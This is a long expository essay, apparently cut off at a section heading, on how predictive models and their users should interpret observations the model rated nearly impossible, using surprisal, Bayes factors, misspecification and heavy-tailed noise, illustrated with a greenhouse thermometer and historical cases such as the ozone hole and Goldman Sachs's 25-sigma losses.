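# How a learned model should respond to an input it rated almost impossible

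## What it means for a model to rate an input almost impossible

People fit a predictive model to examples so that it can assign probabilities to observations before they arrive. Weather services use such models to forecast rain, banks use them to flag odd card payments, and chatbots use them to assign a probability to each word that could come next. Eventually a model receives an input it rated almost impossible, and whoever relies on the model has to decide whether something rare happened, the input is false, or the model is wrong.

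Scientists argued about whether to discard extreme observations long before there were computers. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, traces the dispute to the astronomer Bessel, who wrote in 1838 that he had never discarded an observation merely because it lay far from the others. By 1884 a writer named Wright was recommending a fixed cut-off because it would reject only about one good observation in a thousand. Neither policy depends on why an observation lies so far out, which is the harder question.

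### One reading from a thermometer

A thermometer in a heated greenhouse records the temperature every minute. After a year the owner has 525,600 readings, which average 20°C and mostly fall within a degree or two of that. The weather, the heating and the instrument together determine how probable each reading is. This probability distribution is called the *training distribution* because the model's training examples come from it. The owner sees only the sample, but can choose a shape, here the bell curve of the normal distribution, and fit it to the readings, with its centre at 20°C and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 degree. The probabilities that the fitted curve gives for the next reading are the model's *predictive distribution*.

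The data include enough readings near 20 degrees to reveal a bad fit, but hardly any in the *tail*, the part of a distribution far from its centre. A reading with a true chance of one in a billion would turn up about once in 1,900 years, so a year of data cannot show whether the curve has the right height there. The model still gives a number, which comes from the owner's decision to use a bell curve. Grubbs (1974), in *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, warned experimenters against taking such numbers too literally, because almost every test for outliers assumes a normal distribution.

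One morning the display shows 25.0, five standard deviations above the centre. The model gives a reading of 25 or more a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If the readings are independent, one that high would occur on average once every seven years, or slightly more often.

### Surprisal, and why density is not probability

*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what it then observed. In base 2 it is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A one-in-a-million event has a surprisal of about 20 bits, the same as twenty heads in a row from a fair coin, and a greenhouse reading of 25 or more has about 22. Surprisal is zero for a certain event and infinite for an event with probability zero.

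Temperature varies continuously, so the probability of exactly 25 degrees is zero. The height of the bell curve is a probability *density*, an amount of probability per degree, which must be multiplied by a width to give a probability. At 20 degrees the height is about 0.40 per degree Celsius, so a display that rounds to tenths will show 20.0 about 4% of the time. Converting to Fahrenheit lowers the height to 0.22, because the same probability is spread over 1.8 times as many degrees, but it doesn't change the 4%.

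Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, take this dependence on units to its limit. Suppose the owner replaces each temperature with its percentile under the model. No information is lost, because the percentiles can be converted back, but the density is now the same everywhere, including at the points that correspond to 20 and 25 degrees. The probability of a reading at 25 or above is still one in 3.5 million, but density no longer distinguishes those readings from the rest. They conclude that even a perfect density model cannot identify anomalies without an added assumption about what should count as one. Low probability alone is not enough either, because a range of temperatures around 20, less than a millionth of a degree wide, is just as improbable as the whole tail above 25. The tail gets attention because faults and changes in the greenhouse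 would tend to put readings there.

Even an ordinary input gets a tiny probability if it is long. Each reading on the rounded display carries about 5.4 bits on average, so an ordinary day of 1,440 readings carries about 7,700 bits, and any other ordinary day is about as improbable. The most probable day, at about 6,700 bits, is one on which the display shows 20.0 every minute, and any gardener who saw it would conclude that the thermometer had stuck. Le Lan and Dinh describe how, in many dimensions, most of a normal distribution's probability lies in a shell some way out from the centre, although the density peaks at the centre itself. For long inputs, it is therefore useful to compare an input's surprisal with that of typical samples from the model, and a gap in either direction can be a warning.

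### Three explanations

The reading of 25.0 could be a *rare draw from a correct model*, such as an unusually still and sunny morning of the kind that comes once in several years. It could be a *faulty or deceptive report*, if a digit flipped in transmission, sunlight fell directly on the sensor, or someone held a lamp to it as a prank. Or the *model could be wrong or out of date*, perhaps because the gardener has changed the heating or the recorded year had no heat wave.

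Anscombe similarly separated three sources of variation in ordinary measurements: the inherent variability of the thing under study, measurement error (misreading the instrument or making an arithmetic mistake), and execution error, such as measuring the height of somebody who does not belong to the population. The right treatment of an extreme value depends on its cause. Grubbs would keep one that came from random variation and process it like any other. If a gross error produced the value and nobody can correct it, Anscombe saw no reason to keep any record of it. If the population has more extreme members than a normal curve predicts, he thought an analyst might leave the value out of an average but should still report it.

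The word "deceptive" matters because a model's user often has only a report of an event. The physicist E. T. Jaynes makes this point in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his book *Probability Theory*. According to published results, a Mrs Stewart correctly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 hidden cards, while chance predicts 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. Jaynes still did not believe in telepathy. He counted clerical errors, selective reporting, tricks with mirrors and fraud as deception, and argued that a reader who starts out thinking deception more likely than telepathy should become more convinced of deception after seeing even more sensational figures.

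People can also explain away an awkward report by stretching their model to fit it. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a chatroom story about a man with chest pains whom an ambulance crew had examined and left at home. The story clashed with what he knew of ambulance crews, but he talked himself into an explanation, and later learned that the man had made it up. He concluded, "Either Your Model Is False Or This Story Is Wrong". This rule omits the possibility that the model is right and the story is a true account of a rare event, which someone who hears thousands of stories a year can't ignore.

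All three explanations were possible when the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, describe how NASA's satellite software used 21 standard ozone profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead), and flagged values far outside that range as unreliable. In June 1984, the team processed the readings from the previous September and October and found many flagged values over Antarctica. They first suspected the instrument, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled that out. They then compared the satellite's readings with those from the trusted South Pole station, which were normal and about twice as high.

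The station was wrong, presumably through an operator's mistake, and its staff later retracted the figures. Data from the following October agreed with the satellite. The expectation that ozone would decline by about 1% a decade had been wrong. The faulty report was the one that looked ordinary, so an unsurprising input is not necessarily true. A single low value would not have proved much either, since satellites had recorded readings near 200 over Antarctica as early as 1970. Nobody had foreseen the large fall over the years, which a British team working from its own ground station published in May 1985.

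### Bayes' rule and the meanings of "confidence"

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how an observation should change the probabilities of hypotheses. Multiply the probability a hypothesis had beforehand by the probability it gave to the observation, then divide by the probability of that observation averaged over every hypothesis on the list. For a parameter θ (an adjustable setting of the model) and data y:

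p(θ | y) = p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(y), where p(y) = ∫ p(θ) p(y | θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the *prior*, p(y | θ) the *likelihood* and p(θ | y) the *posterior*, the probabilities after taking the data into account. For continuous data the likelihood is a density, but the units cancel in the division.

Suppose the owner knows that the gardener set the thermostat to either 20 or 22 degrees, thinks the two equally likely, and assumes that readings scatter around the setting with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A reading of 22 is 7.4 times as likely at the higher setting as at the lower one, so it raises the probability of the higher setting from 50% to 88%. A reading of 30 would raise the odds for the higher setting to more than 60 million to 1, but even at that setting, the chance of a reading of 30 or above was less than one in a quadrillion.

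"Confidence" could mean three things here. *Certainty about a parameter or hypothesis* has risen, from even odds to near certainty that the thermostat is at 22. *Certainty about the next prediction* has also risen, because the model now forecasts from one bell curve instead of a blend of two. *Trust in the model as a whole* should have collapsed, because the greenhouse may be on fire. Certainty about a parameter also doesn't guarantee certainty about the next prediction. A year of readings can pin the average temperature down to a few thousandths of a degree, while the next reading will still vary by a whole degree.

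The calculation hides the collapse because it divides by p(y). This denominator measures how well the whole list of hypotheses predicted the reading, and in this example it is tiny. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1, as they would after any reading. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, contrast an idealised Bayesian agent, which is certain that some setting of θ is the exact and complete truth, with the scientist who uses the model and has no such certainty. They argue that comparing posterior probabilities across candidate models does not reveal what is wrong with all of them, so the scientist has to look for that separately, for instance by comparing real data with data simulated from the fitted model.

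The same thing happens when the parameter can take any value. If the owner's prior for the thermostat is a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 30 gives a posterior centred on 25 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A reading of 20 would have narrowed it by exactly as much. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, trace this to conjugate priors, which keep their mathematical form when updated, so that learning averages the prior and the data. The average hides the conflict, "giving a false sense of certainty". *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) notes that in the normal case the posterior settles between the two sources of information and is consistent with neither.

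### Misspecified models

A statistical model is a family of distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines a model as *misspecified* when no setting matches the process that produces the data. A model can be out of date without being misspecified. If the gardener moves the thermostat to 25 degrees, the old fit fails, but the family still includes a bell curve centred on 25, and refitting to new data will find it. If a faulty valve makes the greenhouse swing between 16 and 24 degrees, the model is misspecified because no single bell curve can match the temperatures.

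More data will not help in that second case. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that, for a finite list of settings, the posterior concentrates on the setting closest to the truth as observations accumulate, whether or not the truth is on the list. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprisal of the data under a setting compared with the true distribution. If the swinging greenhouse is modelled with a bell curve whose width is fixed at 1 degree, the closest centre is 20, so the owner would grow more and more certain of a temperature that the greenhouse almost never has. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) also warns that the closest setting may not be meaningful when the data contain outliers or contamination, to which this divergence is especially sensitive.

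By the strict definition, nearly every model is misspecified, and Shalizi (2026), in *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, thinks there are very few situations in which anyone should believe otherwise. We can therefore usually assume a model is imperfect before seeing a surprising input, but the input may show that the imperfection matters for the task. The line between a bad report and a bad model is not always sharp. Jewson points out that statisticians usually blame an outlier on the data, but the model could equally be missing a component. A greenhouse model with a term for sensor faults, for example, would treat sunlight on the thermometer as an ordinary possibility.

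### How a neural network differs

A textbook Bayesian model averages its predictions over the whole posterior, so uncertainty about the parameters widens the forecast. Training a neural network ordinarily produces a single set of *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the network predicts as if those weights were correct. It has no explicit list of rival hypotheses and usually no posterior, so when a near-impossible input arrives, Bayes' rule has nothing to shift probability towards. The surprisal is large, but the weights stay the same unless somebody trains the network further. Engineers can approximate a posterior, for example by training several networks and comparing their answers, but ordinary training doesn't include this step.

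Many networks do not rate their inputs. An image classifier assigns probabilities to labels given an image, and these sum to 1 whether the image is a photograph of a cat or television static. A 99% probability for a label reflects certainty about the prediction and does not show how likely such an image was. Other networks assign a density to whole inputs, and engineers use that learned density in place of the true one, which Le Lan and Dinh observe is seldom available. Language models assign probabilities to text as it arrives. *In-context learning* gives them a partial substitute for updating, because material in the prompt changes the probabilities of the words that follow without changing the weights.

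## When a low probability counts against the model

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, every possible sequence of heads and tails has the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Yet a hundred heads in a row would convince almost anyone that the coin was not fair, while a jumbled sequence would bother nobody.

Sports Illustrated's *A very big deal at the ladies bridge club* (1963) describes a similar case in a bridge game. The first deal of the evening was ordinary. On the second, each of the four players picked up a complete suit, and Ethel Hay, who held the spades, murmured, "I think something's wrong". The odds against four complete suits are about 2.2 × 10²⁷ to 1. Nobody remarked on the first deal, even though its exact cards were 24 times less probable than that, because four suits can be shared among four players in 24 ways.

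### Rare events and surprising ones

The mathematician Warren Weaver separated rarity from surprise in 1948. His surprise index, as Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, sets it out, compares the probability of what happened with the probabilities of everything that could have happened. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, its index is

Sᵢ = (p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …) / pᵢ

The sum in the numerator is the probability that the model gives, on average, to whatever occurs. If N outcomes are equally likely, each has an index of 1, so none is surprising even when N is large and each is rare. But nearly everyone has two legs, so if the outcome is the number of legs on a randomly chosen person, the numerator is close to 1 and any number other than two gets a very large index.

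For 100 coin tosses recorded in order, the index is 1 for every string, including 100 heads. If we record only the number of heads, the index is about 0.7 for 50 heads and about 7 × 10²⁸ for 100 heads. The index matches intuition only after somebody has decided to count heads, and it doesn't explain that choice.

In the 1950s the statistician I. J. Good extended Weaver's index to a family of measures. One of them is the surprisal of the actual outcome minus the average surprisal under the model. On the greenhouse thermometer, a reading of 25.0 has a surprisal about 17 bits above average, while the stuck thermometer's day of unbroken 20.0s is about 1,000 bits below.

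One safeguard is to choose the grouping before seeing the result. *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (2018) compares this with a physicist who names a target region in advance, such as everything more than two standard deviations from the mean. The paper treats a result in that region as meaningful because nobody drew the target around it afterwards. But 100 heads in a row would be surprising even if nobody had named that outcome in advance.

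Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that people feel surprise when they find a pattern, meaning data with a short description, where their model implies only noise. In their example, a person has to copy out all 30 symbols to pass on a jumbled string of 30 coin tosses, but can describe a string of 30 zeros in 18 characters, as "Print thirty zeros". Simple patterns are extremely rare in random draws, and presumably much more common when something else is producing the data. In 2009 the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row. Any other specified pair of draws would have been just as improbable, but officials set up a commission to investigate this one, since a faulty drum or a corrupt employee could produce a repeat.

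### A rival that predicts better

Bayes' rule makes the role of the alternative explicit. For two hypotheses it reduces to a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that before any tosses there is one chance in a million that the coin has two heads. A two-headed coin is certain to give 100 heads in 100 tosses, and a fair coin does so with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the Bayes factor is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The odds that the coin has two heads rise from a million to one against to about 10²⁴ to one in favour. After 20 heads the two hypotheses would have been about equally probable, and after 30 the two-headed coin would have been about a thousand times more probable.

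*Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), the chapter in which Jaynes discusses Mrs Stewart, credits Good with using probability theory backwards to measure how strongly people believe things. If someone would begin to take a two-headed coin as seriously as a fair one only after twenty heads in a row, their prior for the two-headed coin was about one in a million, whether or not they had ever put a number on it.

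We can also predict the jumbled string perfectly by supposing that somebody engineered the coin to produce exactly that string. The Bayes factor in favour of this hypothesis is the same 1.3 × 10³⁰. But there is one such hypothesis for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, and we have to divide the total prior probability of an engineered coin among them. If that total is one in a million and nothing singles out this string beforehand, the division cancels the Bayes factor exactly, and the probability that somebody engineered the coin is still one in a million after the tosses.

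A low probability counts against a model when a rival predicts the observation far better and has a large enough prior. The prior is large enough if, multiplied by the probability the rival gave the observation, it is at least comparable to the same product for the original model. In the bridge example, the rival's product was far larger. A new pack comes sorted by suit, and two perfect riffle shuffles rearrange it so that an ordinary deal gives each player one suit. Even if that happened only once in a billion deals, it would be about 10¹⁸ times as likely as four complete suits from a well-shuffled pack, so Mrs Hay was right to be suspicious even without considering practical jokes.

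### A reading of 26 degrees

When the greenhouse display shows 26 degrees, either the thermometer or the model could be at fault. Under the fitted bell curve, a reading of 26 or more is at least six standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Before seeing the reading, the owner thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the gardener has changed the heating, in which case a reading that high would have probability 10⁻³. There is also one chance in a thousand that the thermometer is faulty, in which case it would show 26 or more with probability 10⁻².

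Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives about 10⁻⁹ for the original model, 10⁻⁶ for the changed heating and 10⁻⁵ for the fault. Dividing each product by their total gives the posterior probabilities in the fourth column below. The last column shows the effect of a second thermometer, independent of the first, also reading 26 or more.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the first reading | After one thermometer | After two agree |
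|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, rare event | 0.998 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Changed heating | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 9% | 99.9% |
| Faulty thermometer | 0.001 | 10⁻² | 91% | 0.01% |

After one reading, the original model is almost ruled out, but the most likely explanation is a broken thermometer, and refitting the model to the reading would probably be a mistake. A matching reading from the second thermometer reverses this conclusion. Both thermometers hang in the same air, so if the air really is at 26 degrees, the second will almost certainly agree with the first. If the air is at 20 and the first thermometer is broken, the second will agree only if it is also broken and shows a similar false value, which has a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵. The product for the fault drops from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, while the products for the other two explanations hardly change.

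This depends heavily on the thermometers being independent. Suppose they share a power supply, and there is a one in ten chance that whatever corrupted the first reading also corrupted the second. The product for a fault is then 10⁻⁶, the same as for changed heating, so the odds between them are even. The second thermometer also doesn't help distinguish changed heating from a rare event. Their ratio stays at a thousand to one because the air is hot under both explanations. A reading on another day would help distinguish them, if the weather on the two days is unrelated.

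The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* follows the statistician Richard Royall in separating three questions that people often confuse: whether a result is evidence for something, how strongly to believe it, and what to do. The first reading is ten times as probable under a fault as under changed heating, and since the two have equal priors, the owner should now consider a fault ten times as likely. But a 9% chance that the plants are overheating may be enough reason to walk over to the greenhouse, where the owner can take a second reading.

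### How a strong report revives deception

Jaynes's treatment of telepathy has the same structure, with dishonesty or error in place of the faulty thermometer. Mrs Stewart scored 25.8 standard deviations above chance. *Miracles and why not to believe them* gives the probability of that score by chance as 3.15 × 10⁻¹³⁹. If chance and telepathy were the only explanations, anyone who did not start out thinking telepathy extremely improbable would have to accept it. Jaynes calculates that their posterior probability for telepathy would have over a hundred nines after the decimal point.

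Jaynes then adds deception to the list. Trickery or bad record-keeping could produce the published figures about as easily as real telepathy could, so the Bayes factor between deception and telepathy is close to 1, and the report barely changes the odds between them. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at about 10⁻¹⁰. If the prior for deception is one in a thousand, which is generous to the experimenters, deception ends up ten million times as probable as telepathy. The result rules out chance, and nearly all of its probability passes to deception, a remote possibility that readers had little reason to consider before the report.

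Another 37,100 guesses under the same conditions would not change this, since deception would explain those too. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* concludes that advocates of telepathy must get the reader's total probability for deception below the probability for telepathy. The many parts of that total include cheating by subjects, unconscious cueing and multiple end points, all listed in *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)* (2012). Multiple end points means that the experimenters can choose among several ways of counting a success.

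Readers who reason in this way will sometimes reject the truth. Jaynes recalls that in Laplace's youth educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore, and changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. When Jaynes and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, announced a method that improved the resolution of certain signals by orders of magnitude, other researchers did not believe them at first. Jaynes thought they would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once. He and Bretthorst eventually convinced them by giving away the software, so that doubters could try it on data of their own choosing. Like the second thermometer, these tests made it hard to explain every result by one error or one dishonest person.

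### The chance that the calculation is wrong

So far the model's own figure of 10⁻⁹ has gone unquestioned. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small probability in a risk report is really the probability of the event *given that the argument behind it is sound*. Write X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

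Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the reader's overall probability, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁶. Before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen, the reader's probability should therefore be just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. These are the same numbers as for the original model and the changed heating, with the thermometer left out. If the catastrophe does happen, Bayes' rule makes the argument about a thousand times as likely to be flawed as sound.

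A one-in-a-thousand chance of serious error is a reasonable estimate for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and only some serious errors lead to retraction. They distinguish mistakes in the background theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a mistake in the model. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

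Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. They pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if the planet had been destroyed. Their corrected bound was below 10⁻¹² a year, so the mistake had not made the analysis understate the danger. But a reader who doesn't yet know what the mistake is should still raise a very low estimate, since almost any other number would be higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records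 that the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a meeting on catastrophic risks. At that level, the first term of the formula contributes practically nothing to the total.

More evidence of the right kind lowers the second term. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three arguments. The first was that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. In case they did not, the second gave reasons to think they could not shed their electric charge as a dangerous scenario required. In case that failed too, the third used the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars to limit how fast such objects could grow. A disaster would require all three to fail. Ord and colleagues accepted that such arguments reinforce one another, but still thought the stakes called for more analysis.

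### The 25-standard-deviation moves of August 2007

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. Its chief financial officer, David Viniar, blamed market moves of 25 standard deviations "several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean an event expected once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out what the statement implies if daily losses follow a normal curve. A loss of five standard deviations should occur on one trading day in about 14,000 years, and a loss of eight less than once in the history of the universe. A loss of 25 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, or one day in 10¹³⁵ years. They compare it to winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

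A model that gives such a low probability to something that then happens ends up less probable than almost any rival. Suppose an investor had allowed only one chance in a million that the normal curve was wrong, and thought that if it was, a day like this would come once a century. Multiplying those two probabilities gives 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the rival, about 10¹²⁷ times the figure for the normal curve. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb makes the same calculation for Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. He heard two of its partners defend themselves against charges of incompetence by calling the losses a ten-standard-deviation event. On his figures, somebody who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal curve should have ended up giving it a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

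The losses at Goldman's fund were real, not a measurement error. But the figure of 25 standard deviations comes from dividing a loss by an estimated standard deviation. If that estimate was about eight times too small, these were three-standard-deviation days, which should happen about every three years even under a normal curve. The normal curve is also unreliable this far from the mean. Jaynes found that the normal approximation to the probability of Mrs Stewart's score, at 25.8 standard deviations, was wrong by more than eight orders of magnitude, in a case where he knew the exact distribution.

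Heavier tails can make the bank's account much more plausible. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. If we scale it to have the same standard deviation as the normal curve, it gives a loss of 25 standard deviations or more a probability of about one in 74,000, or once in 300 years of trading. This result contradicts Dowd and colleagues, who dismissed heavier tails in a footnote, writing that even if the true probability were a hundred orders of magnitude larger, it would make no practical difference. *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019) reports the same kind of effect for Long-Term Capital Management, whose loss was a once-in-800-trillion-years event under a normal model but a once-in-eight-years event under a heavy-tailed one.

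Heavy tails do not fully explain Viniar's statement, however, because he said "several days in a row". If days are independent, the t distribution produces two such losses on consecutive days only about once in 22 million years. A good alternative model would also have to allow volatile days to cluster.

### When the rival is "something else"

Each of these calculations needed a named rival and a probability for the observation under it. The main objection to the comparative method is that we often have neither. The list of explanations ought to end with "something else", which philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*. To apply Bayes' rule, we then need the probability of a reading of 26 degrees if something else were going on. That could be anything from a nearby bonfire to a cause nobody has ever imagined, so the probability has no definite value. Ord and colleagues face the same difficulty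 with the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, and say "we really have very little idea" what it is. Maguire and colleagues give the example of a brick coming through a window, which is surprising because nobody had it on a list. They also quote Baldi and Itti, who measure surprise by how far an observation shifts belief among known hypotheses, and who concede that no precise theory yet describes how a learner discovers that all of its hypotheses are unsatisfactory.

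Risinger (2018), a law professor writing about standards of proof in *Leveraging Surprise*, objects that when there are no data to supply a probability, Bayesians more or less make one up by asking people how they would bet. Different people then give very different answers, each with unjustified precision. He cites the evidence scholar David Schum, who said he could easily produce 20 likelihoods and then asked, "would you take any of them seriously?"

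The most useful reply is that a rough range for the catch-all's likelihood may be enough. Suppose the greenhouse owner adds a catch-all, "something else", to the list after the first reading, with a prior of one in a thousand. If the catch-all gives a reading of 26 or more a probability of one in a million, the table hardly changes. If it makes such a reading certain, it takes 99% of the posterior, and the faulty thermometer falls from 91% to 1%. The original model never rises above 0.01%, because a new entry can only lower its probability. The owner can therefore reject the original model without knowing anything about the catch-all's likelihood, but can't be as confident that the thermometer is broken.

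This works only when the model's own probability is very small. If the model had given the reading a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the only alternative were "something else" with the same prior, the model's posterior could be anywhere from 9% to 100%, depending on a likelihood that nobody knows.

Another reply is to make only comparative claims. The philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, as *Statistics, Foundations of* presents it, holds that an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures the support. This comparison doesn't require a catch-all hypothesis. But we don't learn whether either hypothesis is any good, as with the two thermostat settings and the reading of 30. Under the law, any string of coin tosses also supports the hypothesis that the coin was engineered to produce that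 string over the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Only a prior can prevent this absurd result.

Some statisticians would test the model without naming a rival. Howard (2009), in *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis*, proposes doing this with a modified p-value related to the surprise indices of Weaver and Good. His test rejects the model if the observation is surprising relative to what else might have been observed. He also discusses difficulties with the approach. The short descriptions of Maguire and colleagues also require no named rival. But no general procedure can find the shortest description of a string, so in practice people look for patterns they recognise. They also notice patterns that turn out to mean nothing, such as a cloud shaped like a dog, and call them flukes.

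A test that doesn't compare the model with a rival can show that something is wrong, but not what caused it. *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* holds that a single point many standard deviations out is enough to declare a theory broken. That may be reasonable once physicists have ruled out faults in their apparatus, but with the numbers in the table, it would lead us to reject the greenhouse model when the cause was probably a broken thermometer. In a comment on two articles about p-values, Good wrote that a weaker result, a p-value of about 0.05, is a reason to obtain more evidence but not a good reason to reject a hypothesis.

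Risinger suggests giving up the numbers and instead asking people how surprised they would be to learn that something was true or false. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had developed a similar idea decades earlier. People can rank explanations this way without inventing probabilities, though Risinger still wants them to compare the evidence under competing hypotheses. From a ranking alone, the greenhouse owner would know to check the thermometer first, but not how far a second, partly independent thermometer should change their mind, because that depends on how much more probable one explanation was than the other.

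## How the tails of a Bayesian model decide what a surprise does

When the greenhouse display showed 26 degrees, the owner listed three explanations and gave each a probability. Most statistical models have a prior for the quantity of interest and a distribution for the noise instead of such a list. The tails of those two distributions determine how far an extreme reading moves the estimate, and whether it leaves the model more or less certain.

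### Why a normal model's certainty ignores surprise

In the earlier example, readings of 20 and 30 degrees narrowed the owner's estimate of the thermostat setting by the same amount. The prior for the setting is normal with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree, and readings scatter around the setting with the same standard deviation. Readings of 20.5 and 26 degrees then give posterior means of 20.25 and 23, but the posterior variance is 0.5 in both cases, even though the model assigned a probability of about one in 90,000 to a reading of 26 or more.

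This holds for any normal model whose noise level is known. With prior variance τ², noise variance σ² and n readings,

posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

The formula contains the number of readings but not their values, so the owner could work out the final variance before switching the thermometer on.

The estimate of 3 is also odd. It is right only if the setting is three standard deviations above its expected value and the reading is three standard deviations above the setting, and each of those has a probability of about one in 740. This pair of coincidences is still the most probable explanation under the model, because a deviation of d standard deviations lowers the natural logarithm of a normal density by d²/2. Attributing the whole 6 degrees to noise, or all of it to the setting, reduces the logarithm by 18, but splitting it equally reduces it by only 4.5 + 4.5 = 9.

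If the noise instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, a deviation of d lowers the log probability density by 2 ln(1 + d²/3). This reduction grows much more slowly with d than it does under normal noise. Attributing a reading of 6 entirely to error lowers the log density by 5.1, while splitting it equally between the setting and the noise lowers it by 4.5 for the setting and 2.8 for the noise, or 7.3 in total. One large error is therefore more probable than two moderate deviations. After a reading of 6, the estimate is now 0.70 and the posterior variance is 1.12, up from 1 before the reading. A reading of 0.5 would have lowered the variance to 0.53. The surprising reading makes this model less certain because the reading could be an error or the setting could really be high.

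### Six numbers

O'Hagan and Pericchi's *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012) reviews fifty years of work on this kind of conflict. For example, suppose five readings of a quantity are close together, at 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.2, and a sixth is 25.5. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is flat, the posterior mean is the average of the six readings, 5.5, and the 95% interval runs from 4.7 to 6.3. None of the readings is near that interval, and data simulated from the fitted model would practically never include a 25.5.

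The table shows what happens to each model as the sixth number moves away from the other five. The t noise again has three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.

| Sixth number | Normal noise: mean | Normal noise: variance | t noise: mean | t noise: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.51 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.17 | 1.82 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 0.17 | 1.64 | 0.29 |
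| 25.5 | 5.50 | 0.17 | 1.56 | 0.28 |

With normal noise, each extra unit in the sixth number adds a sixth of a unit to the mean, without limit. With t noise, a sixth number of 4 raises the mean by about 0.3, but larger values raise it less. At 25.5, the posterior is almost the same as if there had been only five numbers, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.6. The variance rises slightly when the sixth number is 6, where it is hardest to tell whether that number belongs with the others.

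Estimating the noise level from the same six numbers, instead of treating it as known, makes the normal model less certain but leaves its estimate at 5.5. With a standard vague prior, the interval becomes −4.8 to 15.8, which reflects the uncertainty better than 4.7 to 6.3. But the one bad number makes the other five nearly useless, because the model has to assign the same large noise to all six.

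### A separate error variance for each reading

*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* traces the use of heavy tails to the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who in 1961 proposed giving every observation its own unknown error variance. Most thermometer readings may be accurate to within a degree, but occasionally one is much worse, and nobody knows in advance which. Averaging normal curves over the possible variances produces a curve with a normal-looking middle and heavier tails, such as the t distribution.

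This explains how the model manages to ignore the 25.5. Under t noise with three degrees of freedom, a reading at distance d from the centre gets an expected weight of

4 / (3 + d²)

where the weight is the reciprocal of its error variance. A reading at the centre has a weight of 1.33. The 25.5 is about 24 units out, so its weight is 0.007, or about 1/190 as much. The model has in effect concluded that this reading came with a standard deviation of about 12, while leaving the variances of the other five alone.

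### Whether to reject the reading or the prior

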